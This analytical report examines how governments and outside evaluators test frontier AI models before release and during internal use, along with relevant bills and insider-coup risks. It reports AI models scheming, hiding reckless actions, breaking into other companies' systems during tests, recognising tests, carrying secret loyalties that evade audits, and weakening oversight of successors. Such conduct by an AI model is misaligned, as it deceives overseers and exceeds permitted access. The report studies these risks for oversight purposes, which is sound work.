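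Some private evaluators may have had access for longer. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave evaluators more than five weeks of access to Grok 4, and Google DeepMind reported giving between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off. xAI's answer contradicts the finding by Charnock and colleagues that no company had given more than 20 business days. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders can't check these claims. A few months earlier, xAI had told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before releasing the model the institute was then asking about.

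### An early checkpoint or the launch candidate

A test is most useful if the company can still act on the result and the result applies to the model it releases. Testing closer to launch makes the result more likely to apply to the released model, but harder for the company to act on.

Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to retrain. Anthropic could correct the scheming that Apollo found in an early version of Opus 4 because training wasn't over. But the results may not apply to the released model. An early version may have faults that the released model lacks, such as o1's broken tool calls, and later training may add abilities that the testers never see.

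A launch candidate mostly avoids this problem, but by then any delay cuts into the time before the next model replaces it. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, puts the time between Anthropic's releases at a month or two. Holding back a finished model for twenty business days, or four weeks, would use up roughly half to nearly all of that time. A company in that position has a strong reason to treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

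Even when testing starts fairly early, it can leave little time to act on the results. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch, and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen. OpenAI released the model six days later, which left enough time to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain the model and test it again.

The best compromise is probably to develop the tests and run them at length on a checkpoint, then repeat a selection on the launch candidate. The repeat has to be large enough to detect a change. If testers make 200 attempts with each version and about half succeed, the standard error of the difference is five percentage points, so a ten-point change would stand out but a three-point one would not. A short repeat is nearly useless for behaviour that occurs once in thousands of attempts.

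### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* each time testers run it. The chance that it behaves well in all of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that testers see the dangerous behaviour at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each run, testers have about a 26 per cent chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs. For a 95 per cent chance, they need about 30,000 runs. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI describe a hacking test with 40 tasks and ten attempts at each. Those 400 runs would have given them about a 4 per cent chance of seeing behaviour this rare.

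A clean test result also provides less assurance than it seems to. If testers see no problems in 3,000 runs, they can be 95 per cent confident only that problems occur in fewer than about one in 1,000 runs.

Even a rate of one in 10,000 matters because deployed models process billions of queries a day, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out. If only a million of those queries could trigger the behaviour, it would happen about 100 times a day.

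Testers may get through 30,000 runs in days if the questions are short, depending on the developer's query limits, but long tasks take much more time. UK AISI completed twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its Zero Energy range, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, and testers would have to carry out about 4,800 at once to finish in four days.

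The formula applies only when the runs are independent and *p* is the same in each, which is often not the case. Suppose the model always misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A tester who tries 300 prompts ten times each has made 3,000 runs, but repeating a prompt doesn't improve the chance of finding the bad one. The probability of finding it is therefore 3 per cent, rather than the 26 per cent the formula gives for 3,000 runs.

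Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, *p* is zero for that test, and repeating it won't reveal any misbehaviour that occurs in real use.

Skilled testers can raise *p* with a better prompt or some fine-tuning. If they raise it from one in 10,000 to one in 100, about 300 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Anthropic reports that government testers working on its classifiers built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak step by step into an effective universal one. A search like this can prove that a behaviour is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary use would produce it.

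*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes a way to estimate that risk from a small test. The researchers estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it produced one in a single try, and measure how the highest probabilities grow as they look at rarer queries. With 1,000 queries, they can compare the top 1 per cent with the top 0.1 per cent and project the top 0.001 per cent, or the worst query in 100,000. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast can be sensitive to the choice of test queries. It could be badly wrong if real users ask very different things.

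White-box methods can let a tester bring out a hidden behaviour by changing the model's internal activity, without knowing which prompt normally triggers it. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered behaviours that querying had missed. But the results can be ambiguous, because a model with altered internals may do things that the original never would.

### Why companies limit access

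Companies worry most about theft. A developer may spend enormous sums on training, and anyone who copies the weights gets the finished model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps these risks with the help of 39 experts. Google supported the project. It covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but many of the risks apply to both.

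Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when evaluators can read a model's internals and medium when they can only query it. Querying carries some risk because a thief can train an imitation on many of the model's answers, which is called distillation. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous overall, since someone could plant a backdoor or remove safety training. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative.

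Charnock and colleagues note that trade secrets can also leak through log-probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's architecture, and through evaluators who work for several companies and may inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model in a real cyber-attack.

These are good reasons to be careful with weights and internals, but weaker reasons to keep tests short. A thief could copy more answers in four weeks of API access than in one, but the longer access still wouldn't put the weights on the tester's computer.

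Staff time and launch dates better explain why some tests are short. Company staff have to set up access, answer questions and fix problems, often while preparing the launch. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes custom configurations and roughly weekly meetings, which must have taken a lot of engineers' time.

Deeper access also benefits the company, because testers can find weaknesses before attackers do. More time reduces false alarms, because testers can repeat a worrying result before reporting it. Governments and customers also have more reason to trust a safety claim that outsiders could examine properly.

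Some critics think companies shouldn't have the final say. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, called for mandatory testing and wrote that an institute dependent on volunteered models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. But mandatory testing wouldn't remove the risk of theft, so governments would still need secure ways to test.

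### Which remedies are in use

Testers mostly work through an API, so controlled interfaces are already common. Charnock and colleagues want these interfaces to also support some white-box methods, without giving testers the weights. Companies have offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities in the past, but white-box testing of closed models by outsiders was still only a proposal in January 2026.

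Testers also have confidential material, including questions about weapons. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators use an API that doesn't store their inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers the same on request when technically feasible.

Governments already vet staff for classified work, but Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for private evaluators' access in May 2026. They recommend screening staff, logging sessions and issuing credentials that expire automatically. These measures are a small burden compared with the damage a stolen password or a forgotten account could cause, and they are worthwhile even for black-box tests.

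On-site testing would let outsiders work at the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point to precautions that other industries use, such as supervised document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts. The classified testing that CAISI's agreements support may also keep the model in a controlled place, but NIST gives no details. None of the cases in the table is known to have involved on-site white-box testing.

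For frontier models, secure enclaves are also mostly a proposal. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. In principle, a government could supply secret questions and a company could supply its weights, and both would see only the results they had agreed to share. According to Charnock and colleagues, privacy tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient for very large computations and easier to operate. Current enclaves also require all parties to be online at once.

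Better security doesn't give testers more time before a launch. Testers and developers can partly address this by continuing to work together between launches, which OpenAI says can "yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Testers can use that time to prepare, but the developer still decides when they get the new model to test.

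## Training and internal use outside the testing period

Even four weeks of government testing would cover only a small part of a model's development. Developers train a model for months, and their staff may use it for weeks before any outside tester receives it. In 2026, unreleased models broke into other companies' systems, made progress on hundreds of mathematics problems and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No public evidence suggests that officials discovered any of this through their own access to the models.

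### What testing before release leaves out

Government testers normally see nothing of a training run while it is in progress. Anyone testing the launch version of GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not examine the run that OpenAI restarted shortly before the launch. In the later stages of training, the model practises tasks on computers, such as writing and running code, and some of these actions could affect outside systems if the developer has isolated the practice environment badly.

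Testers also don't see most checkpoints. If a developer saves one every day for 90 days and shares two, testers see about 2 per cent of them. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually much alike, so this matters less than it sounds. But testers would particularly want the checkpoints just before and after a jump in ability or a change in behaviour, and only the developer knows which ones they are.

Some models are never released outside the company. A developer may find a very large model too expensive to offer to customers but still use it to write training examples for smaller ones. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are counted back from the release to partners, so the period can't be set for a model with no planned release. Some of the unreleased models that CAISI has evaluated may be of this kind.

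Developers keep helpful-only versions for their own tests of dangerous abilities. A government tester may get one for a week, while some employees can use it for as long as the company keeps it. The government's test covers what that version can do, but not who else can use it or what they ask it.

The largest gap between government testing and internal use may be in the systems that companies build around a model for their own work. Government testers run a model in their own software, often with a limit on how many steps it can take. Inside the company, the same model may run as hundreds of agents that share notes, use the company's code and computing power, and check one another's results.

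Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. A tester who makes ten attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the company's internal system makes 50 attempts, the chance rises to about 99.5 per cent (1 − 0.9^50). The company's system is therefore far more capable than the tester's score suggests, even though both use the same weights.

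### Timelines for three models

Claude Mythos Preview is one of the few models for which the start of internal use is public. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026, according to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card. The table compares that date with what is known about two OpenAI models.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
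|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use began | 24 February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Private testers' access began | Unknown | 3 June 2026 | By 26 October 2026 |
| Government access began | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 November 2026 (UK); unknown (US) |
| First partners | 7 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | Unknown |
| General release | None | 9 July 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Gap from internal use to first partners | 42 days | Unknown | Unknown |
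| Gap from private testing to general release | – | 36 days | At least 22 days |
| Gap from government access to general release | – | Unknown | At least 7 days (UK) |
| Gap from first partners to general release | – | 13 days | Unknown |

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the first partners did. Officials received a briefing before 7 April, but the briefing did not give them access to the model. If CAISI first got the model in early May, which is only a guess, staff had by then been using it for about ten weeks.

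Executive Order 14409, which had not yet been issued, would have closed only part of this gap, because even a full 30-day review would have started 12 days after internal use began.

OpenAI's staff presumably had each of its models before private testers did. If so, they used GPT-5.6 for at least 36 days before its general release and GPT-6.2 Astra for at least 22, and possibly much longer in both cases. Companies could easily state in every system card when staff started using the model, since the date gives competitors little they could exploit.

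### What six weeks of internal use revealed

Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent with tools. Section 4a of the same summary describes about a dozen parallel assessments. The reviewers came from Anthropic's alignment, security and interpretability teams (interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings). They found no evidence that the model had coherent aims that conflicted with Anthropic's.

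The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the model occasionally took reckless measures to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions also seemed to hide that they had done so. Anthropic had meanwhile come to trust the model more, and often used it "with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than previous models.

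Unsurprisingly, a day was too short. If a model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks, a review of 3,000 tasks would probably miss it, but if staff then gave the model 20,000 tasks a day, it would happen about twice a day. These numbers are hypothetical, but internal use almost certainly involved far more tasks than the review, and more realistic ones. Internal use was in effect a very large test, and only Anthropic saw the results as they came in.

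Anthropic's rules give it some discretion over what it reports about such a model. It revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on dangerous models, on the day internal use began. Under the policy, its risk reports cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic may have to make that judgement when it has only just started using the model.

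### Break-ins during companies' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached other companies' systems during internal testing. Nolan notes that in early August Meta became the third major developer to disclose such a breach, this one by its Muse Spark 1.1 model.

These incidents happened in the companies' own tests, and government testing didn't reveal them. Officials may have learned of them before the public did, either from the developers or from the companies whose systems the models had entered. On 23 July, House members responded to the OpenAI incident with a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Congress could debate the incident only because it had become public.

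By contrast, UK AISI didn't depend on a developer to report the unauthorised actions it recorded in its own cyber tests, because it was running the models itself. Government testers can see this sort of behaviour directly only in their own runs, which are a small share of the total.

### Mathematics by an unreleased model

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9 per cent.

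The public learned how good the model was because OpenAI chose to publish. There is no sign that officials had tested it by then, though they may have privately. Even if they had, they might not have tested its mathematical ability, because skill in pure mathematics is not normally considered a national security risk.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

AI models' mathematical ability looked more relevant to security after December, since cryptography depends on problems that are hard to solve. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found these while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

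*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency had already urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. That warning came on 2 December, so officials knew of the discovery at least three days before the joint statement. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of it from the Americans, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

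Voluntary disclosure worked about as well here as it can. The companies recognised what they had found, told the government before the public, and gave agencies time to respond. But officials learned of the findings from the companies, not from their own testing of the models.

These cases don't show that a company would disclose an embarrassing discovery that no outsider could detect, such as a model that had been sabotaging its own safety tests for a month. In July, the models had entered other companies' systems, so the victims might have revealed the break-ins anyway. The discoveries in October and December also showed how capable the companies' models were.

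### Research on governing internal use

Well before these events, METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that before a model's launch, thieves could steal it, staff could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes.

The fullest early treatment is Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer on governing what it calls internal deployment. It assumes that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first, and it focuses on two dangers.

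One risk of internal use is losing control of AI models through AI research. Suppose a model with hidden aims helps to write the training code and grade the training examples for its successor. It could pass on its aims or weaken the tests meant to detect them. The company might then trust the successor with even more of the work. A test of the successor shortly before its release would come too late to prevent this.

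The other danger is that a small group could gain great power without outsiders noticing. A company that automated its research could pull far ahead of its competitors and the government while the models it sold to the public improved only modestly.

The primer recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and decide which people and AI systems may use a model, and for what. It also calls for an internal body to oversee these decisions, some disclosure to governments, and joint emergency plans. Apollo earns money from testing models, so it has an interest in more outside scrutiny, but the primer's argument doesn't depend on who does the testing.

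California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months by default, though a developer can set another reasonable schedule. A quarterly summary could easily arrive after a model has been used internally for as long as Mythos Preview was before its release to partners. The state also gets no access that would let it check the company's assessments.

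### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might reach earlier stages, depending on how the companies apply it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, in keeping with the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

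The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the president's AI task force, the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

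None of these deadlines specifies a stage of a model's development or use. An internal team is well placed to monitor training runs and internal use, and an auditor could ask to see records of both. But a company could meet every deadline with a team that examined only models being considered for release. The auditors have no date by which they must finish.

The published deadlines also don't include any report to the government. The compliance review goes to a committee of the company's own board. If an auditor found that staff had been using a dangerous model for two months, officials might hear of it only if the company told them.

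The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would make the missing details more important, because companies would have to know which models and stages the rules covered.

### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed outside scrutiny that would begin much earlier. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He wanted companies to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law.

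An embedded evaluator with access like an employee's could see which models are in training, which ones staff are using and what has gone wrong with them, without needing the company to deliver a model for testing. Such an evaluator at Anthropic in February 2026 could have known about Mythos Preview from the first day of internal use, and perhaps before.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower overall pace. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord advocated similar steps for the industry.

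The proposal covers training, internal use and release. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Mythos Preview was a larger jump in capability than most earlier models, so the wait might well have applied to it. If the wait had started on 24 February, Anthropic could not have used the model to develop its successor until some time between 25 April and 25 May. The partners, who got it on 7 April to repair their software, could presumably still have used it for that.

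Whether an evaluator inside a company informs the government depends on who employs the evaluator, what they may report and whether the company can dismiss them. In September, Senator Adam Schiff supported placing evaluators inside companies but wanted them to be "truly independent". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argued that a law should require every company to have them.

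Other critics objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

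Anthropic's lobbying partly supported the critics' case. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the existing FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Amodei's November outline is considerably stronger than the draft Hashim describes, so either the company changed its position within a month or its public and private requests differed.

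### The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how early the government would get involved.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Had the Act been in force, the government would have tested Mythos Preview before 24 February rather than on an unknown later date.

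The draft also covers training. CAISI could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs mentions models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", a danger that testing before release can't address.

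Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing, and no government evaluators would work inside the company. Hashim and colleagues describe no check before internal use, so on their account a company could use a model internally for months before applying for approval.

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It too relies on independent organisations. The original version, which Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with Trahan as a cosponsor, included audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ongoing assessments could cover internal models, and officials could learn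 of a break-in during testing from an incident report. But they would receive the report only after the incident, and neither provision would give them access to the models.

| Measure | Training | Internal use | Release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Voluntary, signed |
| Amodei's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outline for a law |
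| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through limits on growth and inputs | Yes, tests beforehand | Yes, government can block | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No check reported | No check reported | Yes, approval needed | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | No check reported | No check reported | Yes, government can block | Bill |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If it became law on 1 March 2027, most of its rules would start in September 2028. A company that releases a model every month or two would release nine to 18 models in that time, and would use each one internally first.

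### Objections of cost, speed and secrecy

Earlier access would need many more people. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) warns that CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Checking internal models too would add work, because companies use more models than they release.

Placing ten government evaluators in each of the six companies that signed the accord would cost $18 million a year, assuming $300,000 per person for pay, security clearance and equipment. That is more than Transformer's estimate of CAISI's total funding for 2026. The companies could easily afford that amount, and Congress could charge them a fee to cover it. Finding the evaluators would be harder than funding them, because the companies want to hire the same experts and can pay them far more.

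The objection about speed is stronger. If a developer produced a checkpoint worth using every month but had to wait 20 business days before using each one, its staff would spend nearly all their time on outdated models. Companies would also have a reason to relabel internal use as "testing" to avoid the wait. Amodei himself opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

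A sensible rule would probably vary the testing by checkpoint. Evaluators could run short automated tests on most checkpoints and ask for a longer test only when scores jumped or the company wanted to give a model much more freedom. Embedded evaluators could do much of this testing while the company's own work continued, since they wouldn't have to wait for a handover. Anthropic's 24-hour review suggests that companies can tolerate a brief check before internal use, but it also shows how much such a check can miss.

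Supporters of a slower pace see some delay as the purpose of the rule. They think a company should take longer before using a much stronger model to develop its successor, because mistakes at that stage are the hardest to correct. Whether a delay of two or three months is worthwhile depends mostly on how far ahead of its competitors the company is and whether those competitors face the same rule.

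Companies also worry that evaluators could expose their secrets. An evaluator with an employee's access may learn more than what a finished model can do, including how the company trained it, what the company plans to train next and where its security is weak. Any of this would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. This may be part of why officials told companies in August to submit models close to release. Logs, screening and limits on evaluators' future employment would reduce the risk but not remove it.

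Government secrecy is another problem. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the White House to publish its review framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Access to training and internal use would give officials still more information that the public lacks, and perhaps early use of models nobody else has.

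Some of that information could be public without helping a competitor or an attacker. A company could publish the date its staff began using each model, the date government evaluators first had access, and the number of serious incidents in between. The evaluators could confirm these figures while keeping their methods, test questions and the details of any weakness confidential.

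## What this access would show about misuse by company insiders

Government testers mainly test what a model could do for a criminal or a hostile state. Some researchers worry more that executives or staff at an AI company, who already control its models, could use them to seize power. Pre-deployment access would probably not alert a government if someone tried this today.

### The fear of an AI-enabled coup

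The concern comes mainly from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute. Anyone who wants to take over a country normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out decisions, and the plot can fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson argues in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that AI could replace the people a plotter would otherwise need.

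The Forethought report describes three conditions that would make such a coup easier: AI systems that obey an institution's leaders above all else, AI systems with secret loyalties, and powerful abilities that only a few people can use. The possible plotters it describes include heads of state and military officials as well as the leaders of AI companies.

Later work has focused on the hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. That actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state or a company executive.

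In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) is most concerned about company leaders and governments. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training systems, use helpful-only models and bypass security rules. *AI Integrity* (2026) also lists insiders among the likely attackers, because they have direct access to training systems and data.

The closest thing to a real case, though weak evidence, is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended. It came to light when the model was already public, which suggests that open favouritism is fairly easy to notice, though a deliberately hidden loyalty might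 not be.

An insider might not need a disloyal model, because a helpful-only model does what its user asks. An executive could instruct it to help with a takeover. No examination of the model could then uncover the plan, since nothing about it would be unusual.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on pre-deployment tests goes roughly like this:

1. Insiders could base a plan to seize power on models inside the company.
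2. Government testers examine versions that the company selects.
3. Their tests measure what a model can do, and don't show who uses it or for what.
4. So a clean test result says little about how insiders behave.

The first premise is partly established. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that insiders have stronger and less restricted models than the public, including the helpful-only versions that companies often use for research and development. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time.

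Whether such models could give their owners control of a country is conjecture. Banerjee thinks any one of three abilities might be enough to make a secretly loyal AI catastrophic: automating AI research, persuading people with superhuman skill, or controlling robots and other physical systems. Automated research looks closest. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it and approved the results. But automating research gives a company a lead over its competitors, which is far short of control over the police. There is also no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has attempted anything of the kind.

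The second premise has the best support. In the documented pre-release tests, the company supplied the version that was tested, and no published agreement gives a government the right to choose from all the models a company has trained. The unpublished American agreements could contain such a right, but nothing suggests that they do. Testers can examine released products without asking the company, but they can't do the same with a model it keeps internal.

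UK AISI also studies whether models misbehave of their own accord and, as its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes, how easily a monitor could catch them. But these studies test the model, and a tester who questions one copy learns nothing about what an executive asks another. According to NIST, CAISI looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems, so checking an American model for hidden loyalty to an American executive isn't clearly part of anyone's work.

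If these premises hold, a hacking test gives the same result whether or not insiders are misusing a company's models. Officials who put the chance of misuse at 1 per cent before the test should therefore still put it at 1 per cent afterwards. How much a test for hidden loyalties should change their estimate depends on how good the test is. If it would detect one loyalty in ten and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower an estimated 1 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty to about 0.9 per cent.

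### How well testers can find a hidden loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried to measure this. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to favour one politician. In about 70 per cent of conversations where a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. It behaved normally in almost all other conversations.

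They then audited the models through queries alone, giving auditors more information at each stage. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when they also knew which circumstances set the behaviour off. Once auditors knew the politician's name, some methods began to work. The best result came from simply questioning the middle-sized model, where five of 30 answers exposed the loyalty.

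Lamerton and Roger call detection low even then, but an auditor who gets five incriminating answers out of 30 has found the problem. The untrained models gave none in the same tests. The main thing the auditors lacked was a name, and Banerjee thinks the list of names worth trying is short, with about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 people if it includes every technical insider who could reach the training systems.

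Going through the list could still take a lot of work, because testers also have to guess the circumstances. With 25 names, 100 possible circumstances and 20 automated conversations for each pair, they would need 50,000 conversations, and with 2,000 names they would need four million. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search impractical even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. A government with good intelligence about whom to suspect could shorten the list, but not in the four or five working days that UK AISI has sometimes had.

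The experiment used small models and a very narrow loyalty. A model that looked for ways to help its principal in every conversation would give testers many more chances to notice the loyalty, but it might also be much better at recognising a test.

### Whether officials would find out anyway

Companies and testers now talk constantly, which probably makes a plot somewhat harder to conceal. During the safeguard work of 2025, for example, Anthropic was in daily contact with the institutes at critical times. People who meet every week notice odd gaps and changes of subject, and an employee with a worry knows which official to call. But the contact is mostly with staff who work on safeguards and testing, and they may know no more than the government about a project that an executive runs with three trusted colleagues.

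Outsiders who work inside a company may still not see what matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two private evaluators investigated OpenAI's July break-in on site, they could not query the model involved.

Capability tests also give officials some warning. A government that knows GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a well-defended practice network for $168 knows roughly what an insider could do with the same model. It can strengthen its own networks and ask the company who has access to the version without safeguards. This warning seems to me the most useful result of current testing, but it applies to every company with a comparable model, so officials can't use it to identify which one to worry about. It also comes late if staff have had a stronger model for months. The American tests concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical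 dangers and leave out persuasion.

The best reply is that many employees would have to keep quiet about the misuse, and AI researchers often speak out. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 staff signed a petition to slow frontier AI development. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several of his colleagues endorsed the criticism while still working there. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised.

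These disputes were over things that many employees could see. The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 50 people has an independent 5 per cent chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 8 per cent (0.95^50). With three people, it is about 86 per cent. Plotters would also choose people they trusted, so the real chance of silence could be higher.

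AI agents can reduce the number of employees who need to know about a project. This applies the Forethought report's central point to the company itself. A project that once required 50 engineers might need three people and a lot of computing power. Employees may also hesitate to speak. Curi reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The firings may have been justified, but other employees can see from them that they could lose their jobs for sharing secrets.

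Governments also have other sources of information. California and New York require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. California's law also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code, signatories must protect against insider threats and describe how they have used a model in developing or overseeing other models.

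Delaney and colleagues note that the two state laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan, and they acknowledge that their own recommendations on insider threats go beyond current practice. The larger problem is that the company's leaders are responsible for these reports, which works tolerably when the threat is a junior employee but badly when it is the chief executive.

Police, courts and intelligence agencies don't depend on the company's honesty in the same way. But they usually need a reason to start looking, such as a tip from an employee, and an investigator with a warrant can only seize records that exist.

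### Different evidence for models and for people

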